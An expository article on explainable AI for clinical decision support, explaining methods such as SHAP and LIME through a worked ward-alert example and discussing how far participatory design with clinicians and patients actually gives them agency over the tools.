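# Designing Explainable Clinical AI with Clinicians, and What It Does for Their Agency

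## Explanations, participation and clinician agency: the basic ideas

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician predictions, alerts or recommendations about a particular patient. The earliest systems, in the late 1950s, followed rules written by people. Many current systems use machine learning, in which a program fits a statistical model to the records of past patients and then applies it to new patients. Such a model can be accurate but so complicated that nobody can follow how it gets from a patient's data to an output. Explainable AI (XAI) refers to methods intended to show why a model gave the output it did.

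Developers increasingly design these explanations with doctors, nurses and sometimes patients, and many developers say the result keeps clinicians in charge. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study of a tool called AICare with clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics, concludes that a well-designed tool can manage information overload "without compromising human agency". To judge such a claim, readers need to know what kind of explanation the clinicians got, what part they had in designing it, and what "agency" means.

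### A tool on a ward

Suppose a hypothetical tool on an adult hospital ward collects each patient's vital signs, latest blood results and age from the electronic record once an hour. It then estimates the probability that the patient will need intensive care or die within 24 hours. If the estimate passes 0.30, the tool sends an alert to the nurse's and ward doctor's phones. They either go and look at the patient or decide the alert is wrong and carry on.

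In *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025) divide a CDS system into a back end, where the model processes the record, and a front end, the screen on which clinicians read data, alerts and sometimes explanations. The division matters for design projects because nurses can spend months improving the ward tool's screen without changing what the model predicts, which data it uses or when the alert goes out.

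In the United States, regulation already depends partly on whether clinicians can check such software. Under the Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), CDS falls outside the definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions, one of which is that a professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The agency recommends a plain-language account that covers much more than a chart of important variables would, including the tool's purpose, its inputs, and how its makers developed and validated the algorithm, along with what is known and unknown about the patient at hand.

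The guidance includes an example similar to the ward tool, software that analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings and alerts staff to deterioration. The FDA counts this software as a device, partly because it supports time-critical decisions, in which a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. Clinicians may therefore not read an explanation even when it is correct, clear and on the screen.

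### Kinds of explanation

Some models are simple enough to read. For example, a ward might use a score sheet that gives two points for a breathing rate above 24 and three for a lactate above 4, and the nurse calls the doctor if the total reaches five. The nurse can redo the sum by hand, and it fully explains the result. Short decision trees and regressions with a few coefficients can be read in the same way.

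A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after the prediction to a model too complicated to read. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes it as a simpler model that approximates the original. Because it is an approximation, it may look sensible to a doctor (plausibility) without matching what the original model computed (faithfulness). Even so, Gambetti and colleagues found post-hoc methods in over 80% of 31 studies that evaluated explanations with people. Explanations, whether post-hoc or not, can be local, covering one patient's prediction, or global, covering the model's behaviour across many patients.

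Feature attribution gives each input a share of the prediction. The two best-known methods are SHAP and LIME. LIME makes many altered copies of the patient's data, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the real patient. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, used LIME in a prototype for HIV care to highlight the features behind a predicted risk that treatment would stop controlling the virus. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, as the worked example below shows.

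Heat maps explain predictions about images by colouring the regions that contributed most. Grad-CAM, a common method, finds these regions by working backwards through a neural network from the predicted class to the last layer that still holds a rough map of the picture. If the ward tool also read chest X-rays, the doctor might see a red patch over the base of the left lung, but the patch wouldn't show what about that area mattered.

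Explanation by similar cases compares the present patient with past ones. For example, it might show that six of the 20 most similar patients in the hospital's records went to intensive care. Doctors are used to reasoning this way. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review for practising radiologists, Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli, Bagci and colleagues (2026) advise checking whether the retrieved cases represent the relevant patient population.

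A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have altered the output. If the lactate had been 1.5 instead of 4.1, with everything else the same, the predicted risk would have been 0.14 and no alert would have gone out.

Language models can write explanations in sentences. The same model may produce both the prediction and the reasons for it, or a language model may take the output of SHAP, LIME or Grad-CAM, add clinical context and write a report, as *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* proposes. The prose can read like a colleague's reasoning, though Durak and colleagues warn that it may be a rationalisation after the fact.

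To decide how far to rely on a prediction, a clinician needs information that none of these methods provides, such as the tool's record on similar patients or an estimate of its uncertainty. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, an article on human control of medical AI, adds simpler questions about CDS: which variables the tool estimates, what assumptions the output rests on, and whether the figure describes this patient or a population.

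### A worked SHAP case

The ward tool sends an alert about a 46-year-old woman with a lactate of 4.1 mmol/L and a breathing rate of 26 a minute. (Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen, and for several other reasons.) The predicted risk is 0.32. Suppose the tool's other inputs happen to contribute nothing. SHAP then breaks the figure up like this:

0.12 (base) + 0.15 (lactate) + 0.08 (breathing rate) − 0.03 (age) = 0.32

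The base is the model's average prediction, which is what it would predict with no information about the patient. Each contribution raises or lowers the prediction by some number of percentage points.

SHAP calculates the contributions by feeding in the patient's values one at a time and tracking the average prediction. If lactate goes in first, the prediction rises from 0.12 to 0.24, and breathing rate then raises it to 0.35. In the opposite order, breathing rate raises it from 0.12 to only 0.17, and lactate then raises it to 0.35. Lactate therefore adds 0.12 in one order and 0.18 in the other, because in this model a high lactate raises the prediction more in a patient who is also breathing fast. SHAP averages over every possible order. Lactate comes before breathing rate in half of them, so its contribution is (0.12 + 0.18) / 2 = 0.15, and that of breathing rate is (0.05 + 0.11) / 2 =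 0.08. Age lowers the prediction by 0.03 wherever it comes in the order.

In general, with M inputs, and v(S) standing for the average prediction when the model has only the inputs in the set S, the contribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves i out. Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only additive division that meets three conditions. The base and the contributions must add up to the prediction. An input that is missing must get zero. And if the model changes so that an input adds more than before, or the same, whatever the other inputs are, its share must not fall. LIME with its usual settings can break the first condition or the last.

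Each additional input doubles the number of sets, so exact calculation can take a lot of computing time. Software therefore approximates, often by assuming that the inputs are independent. Lactate and breathing rate are not independent, because both tend to rise in very sick patients, so the split between 0.15 and 0.08 depends partly on how the software handles their correlation.

An explanation that lactate is adding 15 points of risk does not show that lowering the lactate would reduce the risk, though a tired doctor could read it that way. *Interpretable machine learning for early prediction of sepsis-induced coagulopathy* describes a model in which a lactate of 2.22 mmol/L or more pushed the prediction towards the diagnosis, a clotting disorder. It cautions that SHAP shows contributions to the model's output, not causes that anyone can act on. *Development and validation of interpretable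 machine learning models* gives the same warning about fertility treatment, where a high SHAP value for embryo quality does not show that changing embryo quality would change the chance of a live birth.

The high lactate may be a sign of an infection. If so, treating the infection should also lower the lactate. Lowering only the lactate would reduce the tool's prediction but leave the patient just as ill, so the counterfactual lactate of 1.5 is not a treatment target. The −0.03 for age means that knowing the patient is 46 lowers the prediction compared with not knowing her age. It does not mean that being 46 protects her. The contributions add up to 0.32 whether or not 0.32 is a good estimate.

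The line can give the doctor something to check. Suppose the patient had a seizure twenty minutes before the blood test. A seizure can temporarily raise both lactate and breathing rate. The doctor knows about the seizure, but the model has no input for it, so she has a decent reason to discount the alert, or at least to repeat the test before calling anyone. People have this sort of case in mind when they say explanations support clinical judgment.

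### Participatory design and its relatives

Participatory design began with trade unions seeking power in the workplace. Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1994), in *User Participation*, trace its background to Scandinavian debates about democracy at work around 1960. In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union decided to start its own project on computers, which ran from 1971 to 1973 and produced technology agreements, textbooks and training programmes. The Swedish DEMOS project (1975–79) assumed an unresolvable conflict between workers and employers, and proposed a model for negotiating over new systems. The Danish DUE project (1977–80) built up the unions' own expertise. A Norwegian law that took effect in 1977 said that employers should keep workers informed about systems for planning and performing work, and stressed that workers should take part in designing them.

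Strong unions were not enough as long as vendors decided which systems were available to buy. So in 1981 the Nordic graphic workers' union and a group of researchers started UTOPIA, to design newspaper software around the skills of the people who laid out the pages. Formal system descriptions were too abstract for the printers, so the team built mock-ups, including a wooden mouse and a cardboard laser printer, and the printers showed what they needed by doing their job on them. The vendor ran short of money before it could finish a commercial version, but health-technology projects still use techniques derived from the mock-ups.

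Participatory design reached hospitals with the Florence project (1984–87), which built systems for nurses' daily work and left behind a pilot that the hospital kept using. Bjerknes and Bratteteig, who had published several pieces on Florence between 1985 and 1988, later argued that it did not support workplace democracy, because it focused on one profession and particular work situations rather than the workplace as a whole. They also criticized UTOPIA for siding with skilled graphic workers at the expense of the women who typed up the journalists' copy.

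They also repeat three reasons for participation that two other researchers set out in 1977. Participation improves the knowledge that goes into a system, it gives people realistic expectations and lowers resistance, and it gives them a right to take part in decisions that affect their work. The first two reasons are practical, and a manager can accept them without giving up any authority. Only the third concerns power, and it has been adopted less widely than the methods. In *Co-operative Design*, a keynote from 2000, Bødker, Ehn and two other members of the UTOPIA team admit that they have become more designers than politicians. They recall from a later project how easily everyone can be seduced by "a friendly atmosphere until the real power issues show up".

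Several neighbouring terms now circulate in health research. Rambach, Gleim and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a review of 37 studies, separate them roughly as follows, with the ward tool added here for illustration:

- Participatory design comes out of the democratic tradition, and future users share in decisions about the technology and about their own work. The ward's nurses would help to decide who gets the alert, at what threshold, and perhaps whether the ward should have the tool at all.
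- Co-design means that designers and people without design training create something together, such as the alert screen. It is one form of co-creation, a wider term for any shared creative work.
- User-centred design starts from users' needs, tasks and surroundings, often to make a product easier to use. Designers might shadow the nurses for a week and then go away and redraw the screen themselves.
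- Consultation collects opinions. Twelve nurses try the finished screen and fill in a form, and the developers do as they see fit with the answers.

The labels on published projects do not reliably indicate which of these took place, and the projects in the review describe user-centred or iterative work more often than co-design.

### Trust, reliance and agency

Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a study in acute care, 79% of respondents agreed that understanding how an AI generates its outputs increases trust, and 47% agreed that AI systems provide reliable and accurate insights. These are opinions about AI in general and don't show what those clinicians would do with a particular alert. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* endorses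 an earlier argument that trust should be appropriate rather than as high as possible, since a bad tool deserves little of it.

Reliance is what a person does with advice, so the evidence for it is their decisions. Someone who relies on a tool too much might still score low on a trust questionnaire. Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The best-known failure is automation bias, in which someone follows the machine despite available evidence that it is wrong. The FDA distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. A doctor who moves a stable patient to intensive care because of a false alert makes an error of commission. A nurse who sees a patient turning grey but calls nobody, because the tool has sent no alert, makes an error of omission.

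Clinician agency is the power to form a judgment, act on it and answer for it, including the power to question, override or change the tool. A nurse practitioner in the acute-care study stated the minimum: "you should be able to override the tool's recommendation." Sense of agency is the feeling of being in control, which may not match how much control the clinician has. Suppose a nurse presses a "disagree" button on the ward tool's alert and feels in charge, but the intensive care team got the same alert and is already on its way. A senior doctor, by contrast, may find the alerts a constant irritation but still be free to ignore them and to get the threshold changed at the next committee meeting.

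### From participation to agency in four links

The claim that participation restores clinicians' control usually rests on a chain of reasoning, which papers seldom write out in full:

1. Clinicians take part in the design, and so the explanations are better.
2. Better explanations give clinicians a better understanding of the tool's output.
3. With better understanding, they accept and override its advice with better judgment.
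4. Because they judge the advice well, they have agency over the decision.

Each link is plausible, but any one can fail while the others hold. If each held independently in four out of five projects, the whole chain would hold in about two out of five. Evidence for one link is therefore not evidence for another, and a project has to test each separately. For example, Wu and colleagues showed sixteen HIV-care staff a static mock-up of their prototype with three prepared patients. The model was not running, and the researchers told participants that the risk levels displayed were not predictions for those patients. A study like this can show what clinicians understand and what they would like to see, but not whether they would accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones, because it gives them no actual predictions to judge.

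Participation may not change the explanations. Rambach and colleagues cite research in which designers used participants' feedback to justify decisions they had already made. Even a sincere team may find that clinicians ask for something the model does not include. The staff in the HIV study considered social circumstances central to their own assessment of risk, but an explanation cannot show the effect of a factor that the model does not use.

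Clinicians can also struggle to understand explanations. In *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 16 studies of hospital staff and found that staff had difficulty interpreting SHAP plots and preferred short, simple displays. One participant in a study of a children's intensive care tool described the "mental gymnastics" of working out what the output meant at three in the morning. The evidence on effort is mixed. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* reports a significant drop in cognitive workload, whereas Gambetti and colleagues found that explanations often added to cognitive load while generally raising trust and diagnostic confidence. Clinicians can easily become more confident without understanding an explanation.

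A doctor may understand the explanation perfectly and still judge the advice badly. Van Dort and colleagues report that hospital staff used explanations mostly to validate the tool's output. The ward doctor would have looked at lactate and breathing rate anyway, so seeing them on the screen can feel like confirmation even when a seizure accounts for both. Durak and colleagues note that explanations can sometimes reinforce misplaced trust.

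The step from good judgment to agency is the easiest to take for granted. A doctor may be right to reject the alert but have no power to act on that judgment, because hospital policy sends every patient above 0.30 for an intensive care review or because the vendor controls the threshold. Bjerknes and Bratteteig distinguish influence over one's own work situation from influence over the workplace, over relations between organisations, and over law. Redesigning an explanation requires only the first kind of influence, but changing the policy or the vendor's contract requires influence beyond the doctor's own work situation.

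The union projects of the 1970s sought that wider influence directly, through agreements and legislation, alongside training. A hospital could similarly give a committee of nurses and doctors authority over the ward tool's threshold and the right to switch the tool off. It could do this even if the tool showed no explanations on the screen, though the committee would then have less information for its decisions.

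## Deciding who takes part and what they can change

A hospital that invites clinicians to help design a tool has to settle early on which parts of it they can change. For the ward tool, at least six decisions matter:

- whether to have the tool at all, when the same money might pay for another nurse at night
- the prediction target, which is intensive care or death within 24 hours
- the data that developers fit the model to, and the inputs it uses
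- the alert threshold of 0.30
- the explanation on the screen
- the override rules, such as whether a doctor can cancel an automatic intensive care review

Early decisions limit later ones. If nurses ask for early warning of delirium after the team has chosen what the model will predict, developers must relabel past records and refit the model. But the threshold is only a number, so a hospital can leave it undecided until the tool is running, if the vendor's contract allows it.

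Most participatory AI projects let participants shape the explanations but not the underlying model. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) analysed 80 papers on such projects in healthcare and other fields. All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface, which includes explanations of outputs. Eight let them influence the type of model, its inputs, its objective or its decision thresholds. None let them decide against using AI, because all had started as AI projects.

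The number of participants is a poor guide to how much influence they have. Marlow, Eckert and colleagues (2023), in *Graphical User Interface Development for a Hospital-Based Predictive Risk Tool*, planned six workshops with 36 health professionals, all about the tool's interface. *Clinician Preimplementation Perspectives of a Decision-Support Tool* (2021) describes a Danish team that held eight "co-design workshops" with only two doctors while building a tool to predict heart arrhythmias. Those doctors worked on the model's inputs as well as sketches of the screen.

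The prediction target can be open to change too. In *Sketching AI Concepts with Capabilities and Examples* (2024), a team working on intensive care generated ideas and framed the problem before choosing to predict whether a ventilated patient was eligible for a trial of waking up and breathing unaided. Designers began sessions with end users, who were nurses and respiratory therapists, after the team had picked this target but while colleagues were still building the model and it was still fairly easy to change.

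Project leads chose the participants in 74 of Delgado and colleagues' 80 projects. One researcher admitted to starting with "the people we could easily contact" and leaving out those the project was meant to benefit. Some teams use stand-ins. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021) mentions an educational AI project that asked teachers to think as if they were the children. A senior doctor who speaks for the night nurses is also a stand-in. For the ward tool, the intensive care team also needs to take part, because every alert above 0.30 may add to its work.

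### Grading influence with Arnstein's ladder

*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) grades participation by how much power people have over the result. Its examples come from American federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods. The table applies the ladder's eight rungs to the ward tool.

| Rung | Meaning | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Participants manage the programme | Ward staff run the project and can end it |
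| 7. Delegated power | Participants hold most of the votes | Nurses and doctors have a majority on the committee that sets the threshold |
| 6. Partnership | Participants negotiate with those in power | The threshold changes only if staff and vendor both agree |
| 5. Placation | Participants advise, and others keep the right to decide | Two nurses sit on a board where managers can outvote them |
| 4. Consultation | Participants give opinions, with no assurance that these will count | Twelve nurses fill in a form about the screen |
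| 3. Informing | Information flows one way | An email announces the starting date |
| 2. Therapy | Organisers treat participants' attitudes as the problem | Doubters attend a course on resistance to change |
| 1. Manipulation | A committee lends its name | A press release cites a staff panel that never discussed the tool |

Arnstein calls the bottom two rungs of her ladder of participation nonparticipation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power. Consultation counts as tokenism even when the organisers listen sincerely, because nothing obliges them to act on what they hear.

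Consultation can still change a plan. In Denver, planners assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shops overcharged them. Residents pointed out that the shops also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. The ladder grades only whether residents could have insisted on that change, so a project also needs to record whether participants changed the plan.

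Arnstein also describes surveys in which poor mothers asked above all for small playgrounds. Most did not know what else was available, and might have ranked playgrounds lower had they known that free health insurance was an option. Likewise, a nurse asked about the colour of an alert will probably answer about the colour, and may not know that the alert's threshold can be changed. Organisers can avoid this by giving participants a list of the decisions at the start, marking each as open or closed, and explaining why any are closed.

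The ladder is a simplification, as Arnstein acknowledges, and neither the powerful nor the powerless are a uniform group. A senior doctor has power over a nurse but may have none over a vendor, so one project can sit on different rungs for different decisions and groups. The top rung is also not always the right goal. Delgado and colleagues, whose shorter scale runs from consulting people to letting them own the process, explicitly decline to recommend ownership for every project. For example, ward staff cannot settle whether a model is accurate enough just by voting, because that is partly a statistical question.

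### Keeping a decision log

A decision log is a simple way to keep track of all this. A log for the ward tool might look like this:

| Decision | Who proposed | Who decided | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the tool | Medical director | Hospital board, before the project began | Nothing; staff heard by email |
| Target | Vendor; nurses asked to add delirium | Vendor | Nothing; the records label delirium too unreliably |
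| Data | Night nurses asked to count extra checks on a patient as an input | Vendor and ward group jointly | Vendor will test it for the next version |
| Threshold | Vendor, at 0.20 | Ward group of four nurses and three doctors, by vote | Raised to 0.30 after nurses estimated the alerts per shift |
| Explanation | Nurses asked for three inputs on screen instead of twelve | Designer | Screen shortened |
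| Override | Ward doctors asked for power to cancel the intensive care review | Medical director | Nothing; director wants every case reviewed for the first year |

Staff made four requests. One changed the tool, one awaits a test, and the vendor and the medical director turned down the other two. Staff also set the threshold. A paper about this project could fairly report that nurses helped to design the explanation and that staff chose the threshold, but "clinicians co-designed the tool" would overstate their role. The refusals belong in the log because without them an outsider cannot tell whether staff never asked for something or asked and were refused. It also helps to fill in the "who decided" column before the first workshop, when people can still object to it.

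Published projects sometimes give enough detail to reconstruct an entry. In *Integrating participatory research and literature review*, a study of AI for heart-failure care, patient representatives, clinicians, and ethics and legal experts discussed their concerns in an online workshop. A separate group of requirements engineers and digital-health experts then used that discussion to draft the requirements developers would work from. After several rounds with a multidisciplinary review team, the final set had 25 requirements.

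### What clinical projects have done

Most published projects give too little detail to build a log from. In their review protocol, *Challenges and Facilitation Approaches for the Participatory Design* (2024), Rambach and colleagues planned to place every study on a nine-stage scale of participation. They dropped the grading because studies either did not report the degree of participation or left too much to interpretation.

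The review covers studies published from 2012 to February 2026, in English or German. After removing duplicates, the reviewers screened 4,318 records, read 64 studies in full and kept 37. They included projects that had only consulted staff, because few projects were described as participatory. Only eight of the 37 studies used explicit terms such as co-design, co-creation or participatory design. Four more used words such as "consultation" or "shared leadership". Several relied mainly on interviews, focus groups or usability tests.

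Rambach and colleagues write that physicians took part in nearly all the studies, nurses frequently and other professions only occasionally. They cite 27 studies for physicians, 16 for nurses and five for therapists, which is slightly less lopsided than their description, but they leave out at least two other studies that included physicians. Participants usually matched the tool's intended users, so physicians predominated partly because of an earlier choice to build tools for them.

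Clinicians were mostly involved in a single phase, usually design or evaluation, and rarely throughout. They helped choose the model's variables in six studies and often helped with labelling data or explanations, but developers mostly chose the model and algorithm themselves. None of the studies provided systematic evidence about a tool in routine care.

Five studies reported paying participants or giving them protected time. Participants directly raised fairness issues, such as biased outputs or uneven performance across patient groups, in only four studies. Responsibility for decisions was explicitly discussed in nine.

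The reviewers coded anything a paper did not mention as not reported, so these counts may miss projects that paid their nurses or discussed fairness. Many of the studies report that participation made tools more usable or relevant, but the reviewers did not appraise the quality of the studies, so the review cannot establish how often it did.

### What goes missing without nurses

Nurses are the largest group in the health workforce and enter much of the data in patients' records. *Bridging the governance gap in health artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that they should therefore have a say in which inputs a model uses and how its training cases are labelled. Leaving them out can change the resulting model, and may well cause resentment too.

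Rambach and colleagues explain that a model will learn from a narrower picture of the patient if doctors alone choose the variables and label the cases. Doctors may concentrate on diagnoses, laboratory values and medication. Nurses also notice small changes in behaviour, how a patient is coping with everyday tasks, and how the patient compares with a few hours ago. Electronic records often have no structured place for these observations.

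An American early-warning system called CONCERN uses some of this missing information. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* (2021) describes how nurses leave signs of worry throughout the record, such as in comments beside the vital signs, but colleagues rarely look at them. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, the protocol for a two-site trial, explains that the model uses patterns in nurses' documentation as a sign that they are watching a patient more closely.

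The ward tool would miss that sign. It collects only the latest readings each hour, so it records one pulse reading whether a nurse checks the patient's pulse once or, out of unease, four times. A developer who talks only to doctors may never learn that the extra readings mean anything. Because the model lacks this information, its explanation cannot show the nurse's unease either. Adding the number of checks as an input might fix this, but it would not by itself give nurses a say in the design.

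Nurses may also want different explanations than physicians do. In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, Jung, Zerlik and colleagues (2026) showed mock-ups to four physicians and four nurses at a German hospital. The physicians chose the most detailed of three displays showing which data the tool had used, while the nurses chose the shortest. The nurses also asked for a way to correct wrong input values by hand, which would change what the model receives. Four nurses are too few to establish what nurses in general prefer, but a project with only the physicians would probably have built the most detailed display and no way to correct inputs.

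Nurses sometimes question what a tool is for. *Promoting User Involvement to Foster Technological Citizenship in the Digitizing Healthcare Domain* (2025) describes a team developing an AI camera to detect deterioration. The team had a research nurse in its core group and consulted ward nurses. The ward nurses saw the benefit of earlier detection but warned that the camera could reduce their time with patients, which they valued partly because it informs their clinical reasoning. If the camera kept nurses away from the bedside, they could become less able to check its alerts.

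There is little direct evidence that involving nurses leads to better tools. *Nurses' Experiences Using AI in Clinical Practice* (2026), a systematic review, suggests that co-design with nurses may be valuable but describes this as an inference, because the studies it covers reported little about participation.

### Token participation and the limits of time

Arnstein's main complaint was that participation without power lets those in charge claim that they considered every side. Rambach and colleagues add that participation can be extractive, when a project takes people's knowledge as feedback but gives them little influence. A clear example would be a nurse who spends her evenings labelling training cases without pay for a product whose purpose she cannot question.

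A project can be called participatory and still only consult people. For *A Proposed Participatory Framework for Explainable AI in mHealth*, Islam, Islam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 137 people in Bangladesh and held interviews or focus groups with 20 developers, explainability experts and clinicians. The researchers then drew up the framework from the answers. This counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder, though it is a reasonable way to learn what people want.

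Researchers who run such projects reply that they do what they can. One told Delgado and colleagues that "participatory" often means two hours, which is better than nothing. The same person added that participants who joined in every decision would not "have a life to live". Others cited management targets, short grants and pressure to publish. In hospitals, staff rotas are a further constraint. In Rambach and colleagues' review, 16 of the 37 studies reported that time or organisational constraints had limited involvement.

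Shortage of time explains why groups are small and meetings few. It explains less convincingly why participants decide so little when they do meet, since voting on a threshold takes hardly longer than giving an opinion about it. An informed vote does take preparation, because the nurses need to know roughly how many false alerts and missed patients to expect at 0.20 and at 0.30, but a project can make time for that for one or two decisions. A two-hour session may also be worse than no session if the hospital later uses it as proof of staff consent. If the team has only two hours, it can use them to test the screen and call the session usability testing.

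### A pilot with heart-failure patients

Patients are usually less involved in the decisions than nurses are. In *Strategic Patient Involvement in Medical AI Co-Design*, Arbelaez Ossa, Boonstra and colleagues (2026) explored what patients would contribute if they could reconsider a tool's purpose. They recruited 11 people with heart failure. The tool, part of a European project, was meant to predict cardiovascular risk and help emergency doctors decide whether a patient could safely go home.

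The patients first took an online course and attended a webinar on AI. They then met in person over two days for five facilitated sessions based on a set of principles for trustworthy medical AI, and finished by designing their own ideal tool. They initially expected to react to something ready-made, as patients usually do, but did much more than that once they felt free to design.

The participants worked in two separate groups, and both turned a tool for clinicians into a tool for patients. Both groups wanted it to consider the whole person as well as the acute clinical measurements. They preferred that it describe risk in plain words, with clear next steps, rather than give only a number, and they wanted it to give no prediction when it could not give a reliable one. Patients would control how much explanation they saw. Because the tool predicted patients' own risk of dying, the groups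 also added emotional safeguards.

The agreement between the groups is encouraging, but both had taken the same course and worked through the same principles, which may have led them to similar answers. Eleven people who can spare two days for a workshop are also unlikely to represent everyone who arrives at an emergency department short of breath. The pilot still shows that patients can produce specific requirements that affect the model, such as new inputs and a rule for withholding predictions.

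It is less clear how much power the patients had. The researchers call their involvement strategic, and within the workshop it was. But the designs go back to the project as input, and the patients warned that funding and rules often stop such ideas from reaching the final tool. Unless the project is bound to act on the designs, this involvement would probably count as placation on Arnstein's ladder of participation.

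AI4HF, a separate European project, illustrates the concern. According to a 2025 release on AlphaGalileo, a research news service, its patients wanted advice on problems such as breathlessness and swelling, as well as a calculator for their chance of hospitalisation or death. The European Society of Cardiology reports that the project engaged more than 200 stakeholders in two years, and that patients and clinicians in a third round were commenting on a first version of the risk prediction tool, particularly its visual design. The project may still add the advice function, but readers could check in a log whether anyone had accepted, postponed or refused the patients' request.

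### When patients and clinicians disagree

Developers can resolve many conflicts about display by offering more than one view. If the emergency doctors in the heart-failure project want a percentage to compare patients and apply a discharge rule, but the patients want words, the developers can build two screens. Jung and colleagues did something similar for physicians and nurses, putting a short explanation beside the recommendation and a more detailed one behind a button.

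Conflicts about purpose are harder to resolve because a project may have the money for only one tool. The heart-failure patients wanted a tool that addressed them directly, but the clinicians in Islam and colleagues' study wanted physicians to act as intermediaries between patients and the AI. Although the two groups were discussing different tools in different countries, people in a single hospital could easily hold both opinions.

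Rules about when to show predictions can also cause conflict. If the tool withholds unreliable predictions, as the patients wished, some doctors may complain that a rough estimate is better than none. And if a patient has chosen not to see her risk, a doctor who keeps her in hospital because of it will struggle to explain the decision without revealing the risk.

A vote would mostly reflect whom the organisers had invited, since 11 patients would outvote four doctors but lose to 20. Delgado and colleagues describe an alternative from deliberation theory, in which small groups discuss the trade-offs with experts and can revise their opinions in light of new evidence. That may reduce disagreement, but someone still has to decide if the two sides can't agree. A workable division is for patients to decide what patients see, clinicians to decide which figures they use in their own judgment, and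 a body on which both have votes to decide the system's purpose. The team should record the losing side's objection in the log so that it can check later whether the feared problem occurred.

### Reducing the effects of hierarchy and workload

Jung and colleagues held separate sessions for physicians and nurses so that the physicians would not sway the nurses. This helped only partly, because the physicians met first and had taken part in earlier stages of the project, whereas the nurses were new to it. The physicians objected to an explanation that used simple rules, fearing that it would create false security, and the researchers dropped it before the nurses' session. The objection may well have been right, but the nurses had no chance to judge the explanation for themselves. A team can avoid this by showing both groups the same material before removing any of it.

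Preparation reduces the gap in knowledge. Jung and colleagues gave the nurses a longer introduction to AI and decision support. Banerjee, Alsop and colleagues (2022), in *Patient and public involvement to build trust in artificial intelligence*, recommend an advisory group that walks patients through building models, starting with simple ones. An hour with the score sheet and a few real alerts might be enough to prepare nurses to argue about the ward tool's threshold.

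Participants in Jung and colleagues' study were unpaid. Unpaid participation on top of clinical work tends to favour people who control their own diaries, who in a hospital are usually senior doctors. Paying for participants' time need not be hugely expensive. Eight people attending four two-hour sessions use 64 hours, a little over five 12-hour shifts. Finding someone to cover the ward is harder, so the project has to book the sessions before the rota comes out.

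Staff who cannot leave the ward can give feedback when they have time, for example by commenting on a mock-up during a quiet night shift. Eleven of the studies in Rambach and colleagues' review used asynchronous feedback, shorter formats or other adjustments to fit clinical schedules. Asynchronous feedback reaches night staff, whom workshops tend to miss, but people who comment alone cannot bargain with the vendor or hear why a colleague disagrees. A project can collect proposals this way and use its few meetings to make decisions, holding at least one when night nurses can attend.

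## Finding out what clinicians need explained

Developers often assume that clinicians want to know how a model works inside. A Norwegian team had a model that predicts an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video, and tried several XAI methods on it, but the explanations didn't satisfy clinicians. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2025) describes an 18-month study of the team as it tried another approach. The team ran the model on nine infants in a hospital's screening programme and showed each prediction to the clinicians, who had already decided on the child's care. After each infant, the clinicians gave feedback and the team chose what to build next.

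The clinicians came to trust the tool because a simple graph let them compare its prediction with their own assessment. Only three clinicians took part, and they had already made their decisions, so the study can't show whether the graph would have improved those decisions. Still, the team had spent a lot of effort on explanations that did not help, which is a good reason to start by watching people work.

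### Observing the work

For the ward tool, a researcher might follow a nurse through a night shift and note when she first worries about a patient, what she checks, whom she phones and how long she has before the next interruption. Much of this is too routine for the nurse to mention in an interview.

For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) joined the morning rounds of six intensive care teams at four hospitals in one American health system. A team typically reviewed five to ten patients in two hours. Clinicians most wanted help with complex cases, in which sepsis is only one of several competing problems. Practice also varied greatly between units, so designers who observe only one ward may end up designing for that ward's habits.

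Observers cannot see what a clinician is thinking, and staff may take more care when someone is watching. Serious deterioration is also rare enough that a researcher can watch all night without seeing a case. About six sessions across different wards and shifts should show how work ordinarily goes. Staff can fill some of the gaps by reconstructing a typical case step by step. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, a study of a generative AI tool in Kenyan clinics, describes seven such "journey mapping" interviews, which traced a consultation from login to follow-up.

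### Interviews about real cases

A question about the last patient who got worse is more likely to bring out what the clinician looked at, and in what order, than "What would you want from an explanation?", which invites a general opinion. It helps to ask soon, because weeks later people usually remember a neater version of events, and knowing the outcome makes the warning signs seem more obvious than they were. Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed clinicians after rounds, for 10 to 20 minutes, about the hardest cases of that day.

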